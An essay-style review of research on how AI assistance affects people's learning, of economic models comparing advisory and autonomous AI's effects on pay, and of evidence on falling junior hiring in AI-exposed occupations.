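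Experienced workers become beginners again when they take up a new tool. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives the average scores as 50% for those who had used AI and 67% for the rest. News reports often describe this 17-point gap as "17% lower", but the first score is about a quarter lower than the second, a larger relative difference than the 17% fall in the Turkish exam.

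The programmers gained little in exchange. Those with AI finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. However, everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The quiz gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them this skill. People who supervise an AI's code especially need it. But the experiment lasted only about an hour. Shen and Tamkin also paid a flat fee and asked everyone to work as fast as they could, so participants had little reason to study the library. More than half of them had at least seven years' coding experience, although Anthropic, which makes AI coding assistants and employs Tamkin, describes them as mostly junior.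 The result may therefore not apply to someone learning to program.

The same pattern appeared, in a weaker form, among people practising fractions. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments with 1,222 participants. In the first, people worked through 12 problems with or without an AI, then did three more unaided. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12, so as to compare only people who could do basic fractions. But people with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the control group lost many of its weakest members. The remaining AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the remaining control group 74%, but the exclusions may have exaggerated the gap.

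The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone on three easy problems before anyone had AI. The researchers excluded similar shares of both groups, which left 585 people. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a much smaller but still statistically significant difference. The AI group no longer skipped significantly more problems, so the evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly, compared with 89% for the control group.

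Participants took all these tests within minutes of losing the AI, and nobody earned more for correct answers, so the result might reflect a brief loss of effort. Fan reviews one trial in which 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

### When students learned more with AI

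An ordinary chatbot has helped under other conditions. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use AI, and about 70% of them did. On a test immediately afterwards, which everyone took without AI, students who had worked without access to it answered 56% of questions correctly. Students with access scored seven percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). They were still four points ahead (0.21 standard deviations) on a surprise test a week later, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

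Cheating may account for some of the immediate gain. Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cut the estimate to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so cheating did not inflate the smaller gain measured then.

These students were in a very different position from the programmers. Most used the full 35 minutes, and correct answers earned tickets in a cash lottery. With AI, they spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes warn that outside a laboratory, students may use AI to finish sooner instead.

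Using AI for homework seems to have reduced learning among secondary pupils in China. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* describes a working paper by Strömberg, Lei and Wu that followed 26,811 pupils for 30 months. AI raised their homework scores by 18% and cut their homework time by about a third, but their scores in closed-book exams fell by 20%. According to Contractor and Reyes, the loss was concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other pupils scored just as well in the exams. But pupils chose how long to work, so those who rushed may also have differed in other ways, such as their interest in the subject.

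Harm is not the typical result across the research as a whole. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomised experiments that tested people without AI after they had learned with it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many experiments in this field tested specially designed tutors rather than the chatbots that most students use. The published average may also be too high. Fan cites a review of AI in mathematics education that found signs of substantial publication bias, meaning that disappointing results were less likely to be published.

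### Who does the thinking

The leading explanation for these mixed results is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves rather than letting the AI do it. Contractor and Reyes express this in a model of a student who wants both knowledge and a good essay but dislikes effort. An AI that explains things makes each minute of study more productive, so the student learns more. An AI that writes the essay gives the student one less reason to study, because the essay no longer depends on what the student knows. Whether the student learns more overall depends on which effect is stronger. Students who care mainly about the finished essay are the most likely to let the AI write it.

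The students' chat records fit the model. Of those who used AI, 61% only had it work with them, mostly by explaining concepts, and they kept most of their advantage on the test a week later. Another 9%, only about six students, used it solely to do the work for them. Their essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later were no better.

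The programmers' results support the same conclusion. Four who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who repeatedly asked it to find mistakes or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, but even they did no better than the programmers who worked without AI.

In these comparisons, people chose how to use the AI, so their results may partly reflect what kind of learners they were. In the second fraction experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. This fits the explanation, but 37 people who had access to the AI and said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. Both groups had practised without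 help, so the AI can hardly explain that difference. The 37 were probably better at fractions to begin with, and three easy problems beforehand were too few to show it. In the same way, people who ask for answers might have learned less even without AI.

Researchers can discourage people from relying on help by deducting points for it, though they can't assign people to think harder. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve logic puzzles in which they arranged six objects according to five clues. During the middle part of the experiment, one group could give up 0.1 points to have the AI reveal where one object belonged, another could do so for 0.18 points, and a third had no AI.

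At the end, when nobody had help, the group that had never had AI placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute than at the start. The improvement was 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. The explanation predicts this order, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. Once the analysis accounted for this, how often they asked made no clear difference. But people had again chosen for themselves how long to work alone.

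Better evidence comes from six experiments, reviewed by Contractor and Reyes, that randomly steered people towards different uses of the same AI. In four of them, steering learners to do more of the work themselves raised their later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. These experiments show that the way an AI gives help can affect learning. They don't establish that the learners' own thinking caused the gains, because changing the tool often changes other things too. GPT Tutor, for example, withheld answers but also gave pupils teacher-designed hints, and good hints may help regardless of who does most of the thinking.

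### Designs meant to protect learning

A tutor that withholds answers can prevent harm without helping learners do better than they would without AI. In the Turkish trial, pupils who used GPT Tutor did much better in practice than pupils with textbooks, but not detectably better in the exam. Hints can be better than no help, though improving on a textbook or a teacher would be harder. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Only the group with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than the group with no help, but the difference between the two hint groups was not significant.

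Withholding answers can also discourage weaker learners, and anyone can get the answers from another chatbot. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, therefore left the answers available but told some learners how much they were relying on them. In the experiment, 704 participants in Britain practised fractions with an AI assistant and then took a test without AI. The assistant gave guidance by default and complete answers only on request. After each practice problem, people in the feedback groups saw a short note about how much of the work they had handed over and what this meant for their practice. People in the reward groups earned points with no cash value, ten for a correct answer but only one if they had asked for the complete answer.

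| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Practice score | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with rewards | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and rewards | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Among people who practised with AI, those who received feedback asked for fewer answers and did better on the test, though the difference in scores was only just statistically significant. They still scored about the same as people who had practised without AI. The rewards made people consult the assistant less often but did not improve their scores.

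The AI-only group did not do significantly worse than the group without AI, unlike in the earlier fraction experiments. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for a complete answer discouraged people from getting one. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for one, whereas 61% of the AI group in the second fraction experiment said they had used AI mainly to get answers.

Another approach is to let the learner make a first attempt and have the AI comment on it. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 968 American adults each had three written conversations with an AI that played someone in distress, such as a person who had just lost a job. Between conversations, some received comments from an AI coach on what they had written, some watched short instructional videos,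 and others did neither. Of those with the coach, 22% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9% of those who watched videos and 3% of those who only practiced.

This is a clear gain over practising without a coach, although everyone's conversation partner was an AI. An AI also scored the messages, on criteria such as acknowledging the other person's feelings and not giving unwanted advice. The coach taught similar principles, so participants may partly have learned what the scorer rewarded. But independent human judges also found the higher-scoring conversations more empathic, which suggests the improvement was real. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement lasted or would help in a conversation with a distressed friend. It also tested whether comments help after a first attempt, not whether requiring the attempt makes a difference.

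### What usage records leave out

AI companies can see how millions of people use their products, but not whether those people are learning. Fan cites an Anthropic report that classified almost half of 574,740 student conversations as direct requests, in which the student engaged little with the AI. That classification doesn't show what the students could do afterwards. Someone who asks for a complete proof may copy it out or spend an hour studying it, and the conversation may look the same.

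Experiments can measure what people can do unaided, but the ones Fan reviews had at most about 1,000 participants. They mostly cover people who are still forming skills, while usage records mostly cover people applying skills they already have. Fan calls this mismatch the "stock–formation gap".

Learners' own estimates of how much AI helps them are a poor substitute for test results. Contractor and Reyes asked the students without AI how much it would have improved their scores on the test taken a week later. The students guessed 25.5 percentage points on average, more than six times the actual gain. According to Maier and colleagues, the Turkish pupils who did worse in the exam after using GPT Base did not realise they had done worse.

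Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, compared years of programming practice with later results, using the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who had used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, most users who showed these signs more strongly gained slightly less in the site's skill ratings. But among newer users who reached a major university contest that bans AI, those whose practice had moved further towards this pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, screen out people who use it to avoid practising but not those who use it to support their practice. The signs are ambiguous because a programmer who is simply getting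 better will also solve more problems at the first attempt.

There is even less evidence from ordinary workplaces. Customer-support workers seemed to retain something from their AI assistant during outages, but those outages were rare. Yao also describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers drafted documents with AI and later did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who hadn't, but junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average. Their scores were more often either good or poor, which the researchers interpret as AI helping some juniors learn faster while doing the work for others.

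Fan proposes asking people for consent to link their records of AI use to their results on later tests without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. No study Fan reviews has done this on a large scale for general-purpose chatbots. Such a study would have to follow trainees for years and test them on problems they had never seen to show whether beginners become experts. It would also need a group that trained without AI, which will be harder to find as more people use it at school.

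## Why an AI that acts and an AI that advises reward different workers

A beginner who never learns to do the work alone may still earn a good living if good advice is always cheap. The price of an AI's advice depends partly on what else the AI could be doing. Ide and Talamàs (2025) build an economic model on this idea in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. Their model is about who helps whom and what the help costs, unlike Autor and Thompson's, which is about the tasks that software removes from a job.

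### Workers and solvers

The model extends a theory that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, in which firms form hierarchies to make the best use of scarce knowledge. Each person has a fixed level of knowledge, *z*, between 0 and 1, and enough time for one project. Every project contains a problem of random difficulty, also between 0 and 1, and a person solves it if her knowledge exceeds its difficulty. Someone with *z* = 0.3 therefore completes 30% of projects without help. A completed project is worth 1, and a failed one is worth 0.

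A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, called a solver. Each request takes up a fraction *h* of the solver's time, whether or not she knows the answer. Since a worker gets stuck with probability 1 − *z*, one solver has time for 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*)) workers.

If *h* is 1/2, a solver with knowledge of 0.9 can support four workers with knowledge of 0.5 each. With her help, the workers complete 90% of their projects, or 3.6 in total. If all five people worked alone, they would complete 4 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.9. The solver gives up her own project but applies her knowledge to four others. Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, describing this kind of job in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

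Knowledgeable workers ask for help less often, so a solver can support more of them. The best solvers gain most from a large team, so they end up with the most knowledgeable workers. When *h* is 1/2 and there are equal numbers of people at every level of knowledge, those with knowledge below about 0.76 become workers and the rest become solvers.

### The price of an AI's time

An AI with knowledge of 0.8 now becomes available. Firms can run as many copies as they have computers for, and Ide and Talamàs assume that this is more than people could consult or supervise.

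If the AI can only advise, the surplus copies go unused and competition pushes the price of their time to zero. A person with knowledge of 0.3 can then complete 80% of projects and keep all the proceeds, earning 0.8.

If the AI can also work alone, the surplus copies complete 80% of the projects they take on. A unit of the AI's time then earns its owner 0.8, and anyone who wants advice has to pay the same rate. The person with 0.3 gets stuck on 70% of problems, and each request for help takes half a unit of the AI's time. He keeps 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.52.

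This is illustrative arithmetic for one person. In the full equilibrium, everyone's role and pay adjust at the same time. The table applies Ide and Talamàs' equations to the same AI, with *h* set to 1/2 and equal numbers of people at every level of knowledge.

| Knowledge | Pay before AI | Pay if the AI can only advise | Pay if the AI can also work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
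| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.30 | 2.00 |

The simple calculation is a good approximation. When the AI can work alone, only people below about 0.23 consult it, so the person with 0.3 has a human solver, but he still earns about 0.52.

Someone who can solve every problem gains from an autonomous AI because it gives her a large, cheap team. Each copy of the AI gets stuck only 20% of the time, so she can support ten. They complete ten projects worth 1 each, and she pays 8 for their time and keeps 2. If the AI can only advise, she has to hire people, who now cost more because they can earn 0.8 with free advice.

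Ide and Talamàs prove that, however knowledge is distributed, the least knowledgeable workers do best when AI can only advise, the most knowledgeable earn more when it can also act, and total output is higher when it can act. The proof assumes that helping takes so little of a solver's time that everyone worked in a team before AI, and that the AI knows enough for someone to want its advice. In the example, nobody would consult an AI with knowledge below 0.36, even for free.

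The size of the least knowledgeable people's loss from autonomy is less certain, because the model assumes that an AI spends as long on each request as a human solver would. If the AI needed only a twentieth of a unit of time, the person with knowledge of 0.3 would pay about 0.03 for advice from an autonomous AI and keep about 0.77, almost as much as with free advice.

### Basic and advanced autonomous AI

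Ide and Talamàs call an autonomous AI "basic" if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI arrived, and "advanced" if it knows as much as someone who was a solver. In the example, the dividing line is 0.76, so an AI with knowledge of 0.8 is only just advanced.

A basic AI competes with workers for routine projects. In one of the paper's illustrations, where the AI has knowledge of 0.425, the best solvers switch to supporting copies of the AI, and some of the better human workers become solvers. The people who remain workers get help from less knowledgeable solvers. Someone with no knowledge used to have a solver with knowledge of 0.76 and now has one with 0.53, and his pay falls from 0.36 to 0.27. Pay at the very top still rises to 2.

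IESE's *How to understand AI's potential impact on knowledge jobs* (2024), a summary from both economists' own business school, applies this to law firms. An AI as good as an average associate would lower associates' pay and increase the demand for partners, so the best associates would become partners.

An advanced AI moves people in the opposite direction. It supplies expert help cheaply, so the weakest solvers return to routine work, while the least knowledgeable people get an adviser they can afford. People in the middle can still lose: when the AI's knowledge level is 0.8, those with levels between about 0.46 and 0.90 earn less than before it arrived. A person who knows exactly as much as the AI always loses, because a firm can rent a copy of the AI instead.

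The dividing line is higher in countries where people know more or communicate more easily. So the same AI could compete with workers in a rich country but mainly replace scarce experts in a poor one.

Ide and Talamàs use these cases to explain why studies of AI and work seem to disagree. Assistants like the one in customer support helped beginners most, as expected of an AI that only advises. But job advertisements for low-level office work declined after ChatGPT's release, which looks more like the effect of a basic AI doing the work itself. Firms could use ChatGPT for advice or to do the work, however, so this explanation risks inferring how autonomous the AI was from the result it is supposed to explain. In lecture slides, Ide and Talamàs propose measuring an AI's "Action Quotient" as well as its intelligence, which would let researchers classify each AI before looking at who gained.

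### When computing is almost free

In the main version of the model, there are always more worthwhile projects than people and AI can attempt, so everyone has work. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) considers what happens if computing becomes so plentiful that firms run out of projects before they run out of computing. Some copies of the AI then sit idle, even if they could work alone, and their time costs nothing.

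If the AI is autonomous, no firm has a reason to give a scarce project to someone who knows less than the AI. All such people become unemployed, four-fifths of the population in the example. Those who know more keep working on the problems the AI can't solve, but their number shrinks as it improves. Most income goes to whoever controls the projects, perhaps a company with loyal customers. In *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, Garicano (2025) describes the end point, an AI that surpasses nearly everyone, as "no human contribution" and labels it "Full dystopia (or utopia?)".

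If every project still needs a person, whether for judgement, accountability or a physical act, people are the scarce resource and all income goes to them. Everyone works with the same free AI, so their own knowledge matters less and their pay converges. Garicano calls this the "Great Compression".

Garicano uses radiology as an example of work that still needs a person. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI was beating them on some benchmarks. Yet demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record levels, which Garicano attributes to unusual cases and legal liability keeping a person involved. This supports his claim that autonomy matters, but record pay for specialists does not fit the idea of pay compression. In the model anyone can fill the human role, whereas a hospital needs a qualified doctor.

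Garicano also describes a way out of mass unemployment. Firms can create new projects for AI by specifying a job, supplying the data and arranging to check the result. If the cost per project, *C*, is less than the AI's knowledge, *z*<sub>AI</sub>, firms profit by creating projects until the AI's time is scarce again. The price of that time then settles at *z*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*, and people can earn something by saving some of it. Mass unemployment therefore requires an autonomous AI, more computing than projects, and a high cost of creating new projects.

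However, this only guarantees that pay stays above zero. If the AI's knowledge is 0.8 and a project costs 0.7 to create, the AI's time costs 0.1. The person whose knowledge is 0.3 completes 80% of projects with its help, but after paying for the project and the advice, he keeps only about 0.07.

Managers partly decide which of these outcomes occurs. In *AI and the Future of Talent*, Garicano (2025) notes that firms can use the same technology to replace beginners or to help them, and that replacing them often saves money sooner. He judged in September 2025 that generative AI was still largely basic. That judgment may already be out of date, since agents can now complete many more of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

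### Learning, mistakes and supervision

The model holds people's knowledge fixed, but the wages it predicts would affect their reasons to learn. When the AI can only advise, everyone with knowledge below about 0.65 earns the same 0.80, so a beginner who went from 0 to 0.6 would get no raise. With an autonomous AI, the same progress would increase her pay from 0.40 to 0.67. An AI that only advises would therefore help beginners the most but give them the least financial reason to improve.

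The model also assumes that failure does no damage and that people always know when they are stuck. But a laundromat attendant who follows bad advice may flood the floor. With an AI at 0.8, a person at 0.3 completes 80% of projects. If each failure causes damage worth *L* completed projects, his net result is 0.8 − 0.2*L*. When *L* is more than 2.5, he would do better to attempt only the 30% of problems he understands.

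In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) use a similar model in which AI makes convincing errors, so people have to check its output and can do so only within their own knowledge. Firms hire fewer beginners and expect them to know more when AI takes over workers' tasks, but can hire people who know less when AI assists workers. This broadly agrees with Ide and Talamàs, but Xu and colleagues also find that firms lower their entry requirements whenever they use AI at the expert level, even if it answers workers' questions by itself. Autonomy may therefore harm beginners mainly when the AI does the beginners' own work.

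Checking the AI's work could also erase the gains of the most knowledgeable workers. The top expert in the table can support ten copies of the AI because she helps them only when they get stuck. If she also had to check every project, and each check took a tenth of the time needed to do the project, she could support only five copies. They would complete five projects and cost her 4, leaving her with 1, the same as she would earn working alone.

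Programmers already supervise agents somewhat like this. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) draws on observations of 13 experienced developers and a survey of 99. The developers planned the work, supervised the agents and gave them only a few tasks at a time, although they didn't always read all the code. They also kept agents away from complex tasks. Agents have improved a lot since then, so developers may now supervise them less closely.

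Experience may make such supervision easier. In a small survey in *From Junior to Senior* (2026), senior developers rated their confidence in evaluating AI-written code between 3 and 5 out of 5, while juniors' ratings ranged from 2 to 5. These ratings don't show who catches more mistakes. If seniors do, the need to check the AI's work would make autonomous AI less useful to experts and even less useful to beginners.

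Evidence from software also complicates the prediction that autonomy raises output. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that coding agents meaningfully sped up development only in settings new to AI. In all settings, they made the code more complex and increased the number of quality warnings. In the model, a project is finished once someone solves its problem, so the later work of maintaining such code is left out.

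### What a limit on autonomy would give up

Ide and Talamàs conclude that regulators must choose between higher output and more equal pay. In the example, average pay is 0.69 before AI, 0.71 with an autonomous AI and 0.84 with one that can only advise. More than four-fifths of people would earn more if the AI could only advise.

But these figures leave out what the AI's owners receive. Suppose there are three copies of the AI for every person. If the copies can work alone, their time is worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 per person, and total output is about 3.1. If they can only advise, total output is 0.84, because most copies are idle. A rule against autonomy would raise average pay by about 18% but cut total output by almost three-quarters. These proportions depend heavily on the number of copies and on the assumption that worthwhile projects never run out.

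The owners would bear most of that loss, so whether people would prefer the limit depends on who owns the AI. If everyone owned an equal share, each person would receive 2.4 in addition to their pay, and even those with no knowledge would be much better off with autonomy. If a few people owned it all, most other people would prefer the limit. A government could in principle allow autonomy and tax the owners, but workers would then depend on it to keep collecting and distributing the money.

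Ownership would matter even more in the long run that Restrepo (2025) describes, when AI can do all economically valuable work. A person's pay would then converge to the value of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income would fall towards zero. Pay need not fall to zero, but nearly all the growth would go to people who own assets.

Limiting an AI's autonomy can lower average pay. In the model, an autonomous AI increases workers' total pay whatever its level of knowledge, whereas an AI that can only advise changes nothing if it is too weak to give useful advice. Restricting such a weak AI to advice would protect the least knowledgeable workers from competition but reduce what workers earn overall. Bengio and colleagues want to restrict autonomy because of the danger of losing control of AI, a reason that would apply whatever happened to pay.

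The effect would also depend on what the rule required people to do. IESE's summary concludes that when a non-autonomous AI always needs human assistance, more knowledgeable people benefit more because they can assist it better. A rule that made people approve or correct an agent's work might therefore favour experts, while one that limited AI to advice would favour beginners.

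## What has happened to the jobs and pay of experts and beginners

The two economic models allow opposite outcomes for beginners. If AI makes expertise cheap, more people should enter skilled work and its pay should fall. If AI does the beginners' own work, employers should hire fewer of them and the most expert people should earn more. Economists have more than three years of records from after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but few show how anyone used AI.

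### Young workers in exposed occupations

Some of the most detailed US figures come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", an existing rating of how much language models could take over or speed up an occupation's tasks.

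They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. With data up to July 2025, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

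The rate at which young people left their jobs fell in every group, and at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the others, so the gap comes from hiring. If AI is the cause, it is displacing young people through reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

US government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) compares combinations of industry and state, such as finance in New York. In the 20% of combinations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

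### Junior jobs at firms that adopt AI

An occupation's exposure to AI doesn't show which employers use it, so Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for firms that had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work. They used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had placed such an advertisement. These adopters were 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

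Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was down about 9% relative to the other firms. Senior employment had long grown faster at the adopters and still did. Hosseini and Lichtinger found about the same result when they compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, so a shock that affected all of a firm's staff equally can't explain it. Junior jobs also shrank by about 7% in occupations highly exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones.

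Slower hiring was again the main cause. Fewer juniors left the adopting firms, which also promoted slightly more of them, but neither change was large enough to explain the fall.

This way of identifying adopters misses firms whose employees use AI without any formal plan. Counting those firms as non-adopters probably makes the measured difference too small.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and the timing of the fall

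US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms were then cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Either could have hurt beginners' jobs and pay even without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and by 17.8 points after adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates. However, their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that junior employment reacted differently to unexpected changes in monetary policy at firms that adopted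 AI than at other firms.

Over-hiring in technology can't explain much of the result either, because the payroll figures change little when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded. But the pandemic affected exposed occupations more broadly. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have ended in late 2022, when the 13-point rise had been reversed, but the decline continued for more than three years afterwards, even after interest rates had started to fall. This is a good answer to the over-hiring explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of other lasting changes that hurt young office workers.

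The fall at adopting firms began in the first quarter of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and few firms could have automated much with it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon, which is easier than hiring people and dismissing them later. They cannot test this with their data. If they are right, some of the lost hiring may come back once employers find that they expected too much of AI.

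Another analysis measured time from each firm's first advertisement for an AI specialist. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before the advertisement. It began to fall about two quarters afterwards and was 8% lower after eight quarters. A shock that hit every firm in early 2023 would not produce this pattern.

Adjusting for education weakens the payroll result more than adjusting for any other factor. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point fall shrank to 9 points and was only marginally significant. In the larger set of firms they followed from 2021, it shrank from 19 points to 6, which could easily be chance. The smaller estimates are better if something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting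 for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger estimates are better. Exposed occupations with few graduates also lost young workers relative to less exposed ones, so a decline in the quality of graduates can't be the whole explanation.

Remote work may also explain the link between AI exposure and junior hiring, since employers may be reluctant to hire beginners whom nobody can train in person. Lambert and Schindler found that the link became much weaker after they adjusted for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to payroll data and still found the link. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead.

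The size of the effect is also uncertain. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and the sample overrepresents exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap was statistically compatible with zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. The 19% figure is therefore more credible for beginners in office jobs than for young Americans in general.

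### Missing jobs without mass unemployment

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. The November 2026 estimate covers workers of all ages. The two organisations attribute the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs, and caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of it. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

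The total also depends heavily on which past trend the calculation extends. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* uses growth between 2015 and 2019, when employment in a group of white-collar industries rose by 1.9% a year, and finds a shortfall of about 3 million jobs. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same jobs, but they also differ as a share of the expected number, at about 4.5% for the first and about 8% for the second. The years from 2015 to 2019 were a long expansion, whereas the longer period used for the first estimate includes a severe recession. Neither estimate identifies a cause, since anything that slowed office hiring after 2019 would add to the shortfall.

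Entry-level vacancies bear more directly on AI's effects. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

Several studies have found that AI has had little effect on overall employment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* presents research by the Budget Lab at Yale, which found that the mix of US occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. City AM's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's researchers found little evidence of higher unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but some sign that young people were entering them more slowly. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from Stanford, concludes that AI's effect on total employment is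 probably small, but that it may be partly to blame for new graduates' difficulties.

These findings can all be true together. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large fall in their hiring barely changes the national mix of occupations. Unemployment figures for an occupation can also miss a graduate who never got into it and took a job in a shop instead. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California's unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

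### Whether clients still pay for skill

The value of expertise is easier to see on freelance marketplaces, because clients compare many workers and their prices before each job. Siddiq and Zhang's *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026) examines whether clients now give less weight to skill and more to price. It covers 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

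Siddiq and Zhang used a language model to convert each freelancer's profile into numbers that capture its meaning. For each quarter, they then used a statistical model to predict how many contracts the freelancer would win, based on four kinds of information: how freelancers described themselves, their education and experience, their reputation on the site, and their hourly rate. They measured each kind's contribution by making predictions from all 16 possible combinations of the four and averaging the change in the prediction when that kind was added. This average is called a Shapley value. They then compared how these values changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed lines of work.

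Contracts fell by 7.0% in the most exposed line of work relative to one with no exposure. The combined contribution of the three kinds of information about skill fell by 7.8%, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last four quarters, the contribution of skill was down 10.1% and the contribution of price was up 1.8%.

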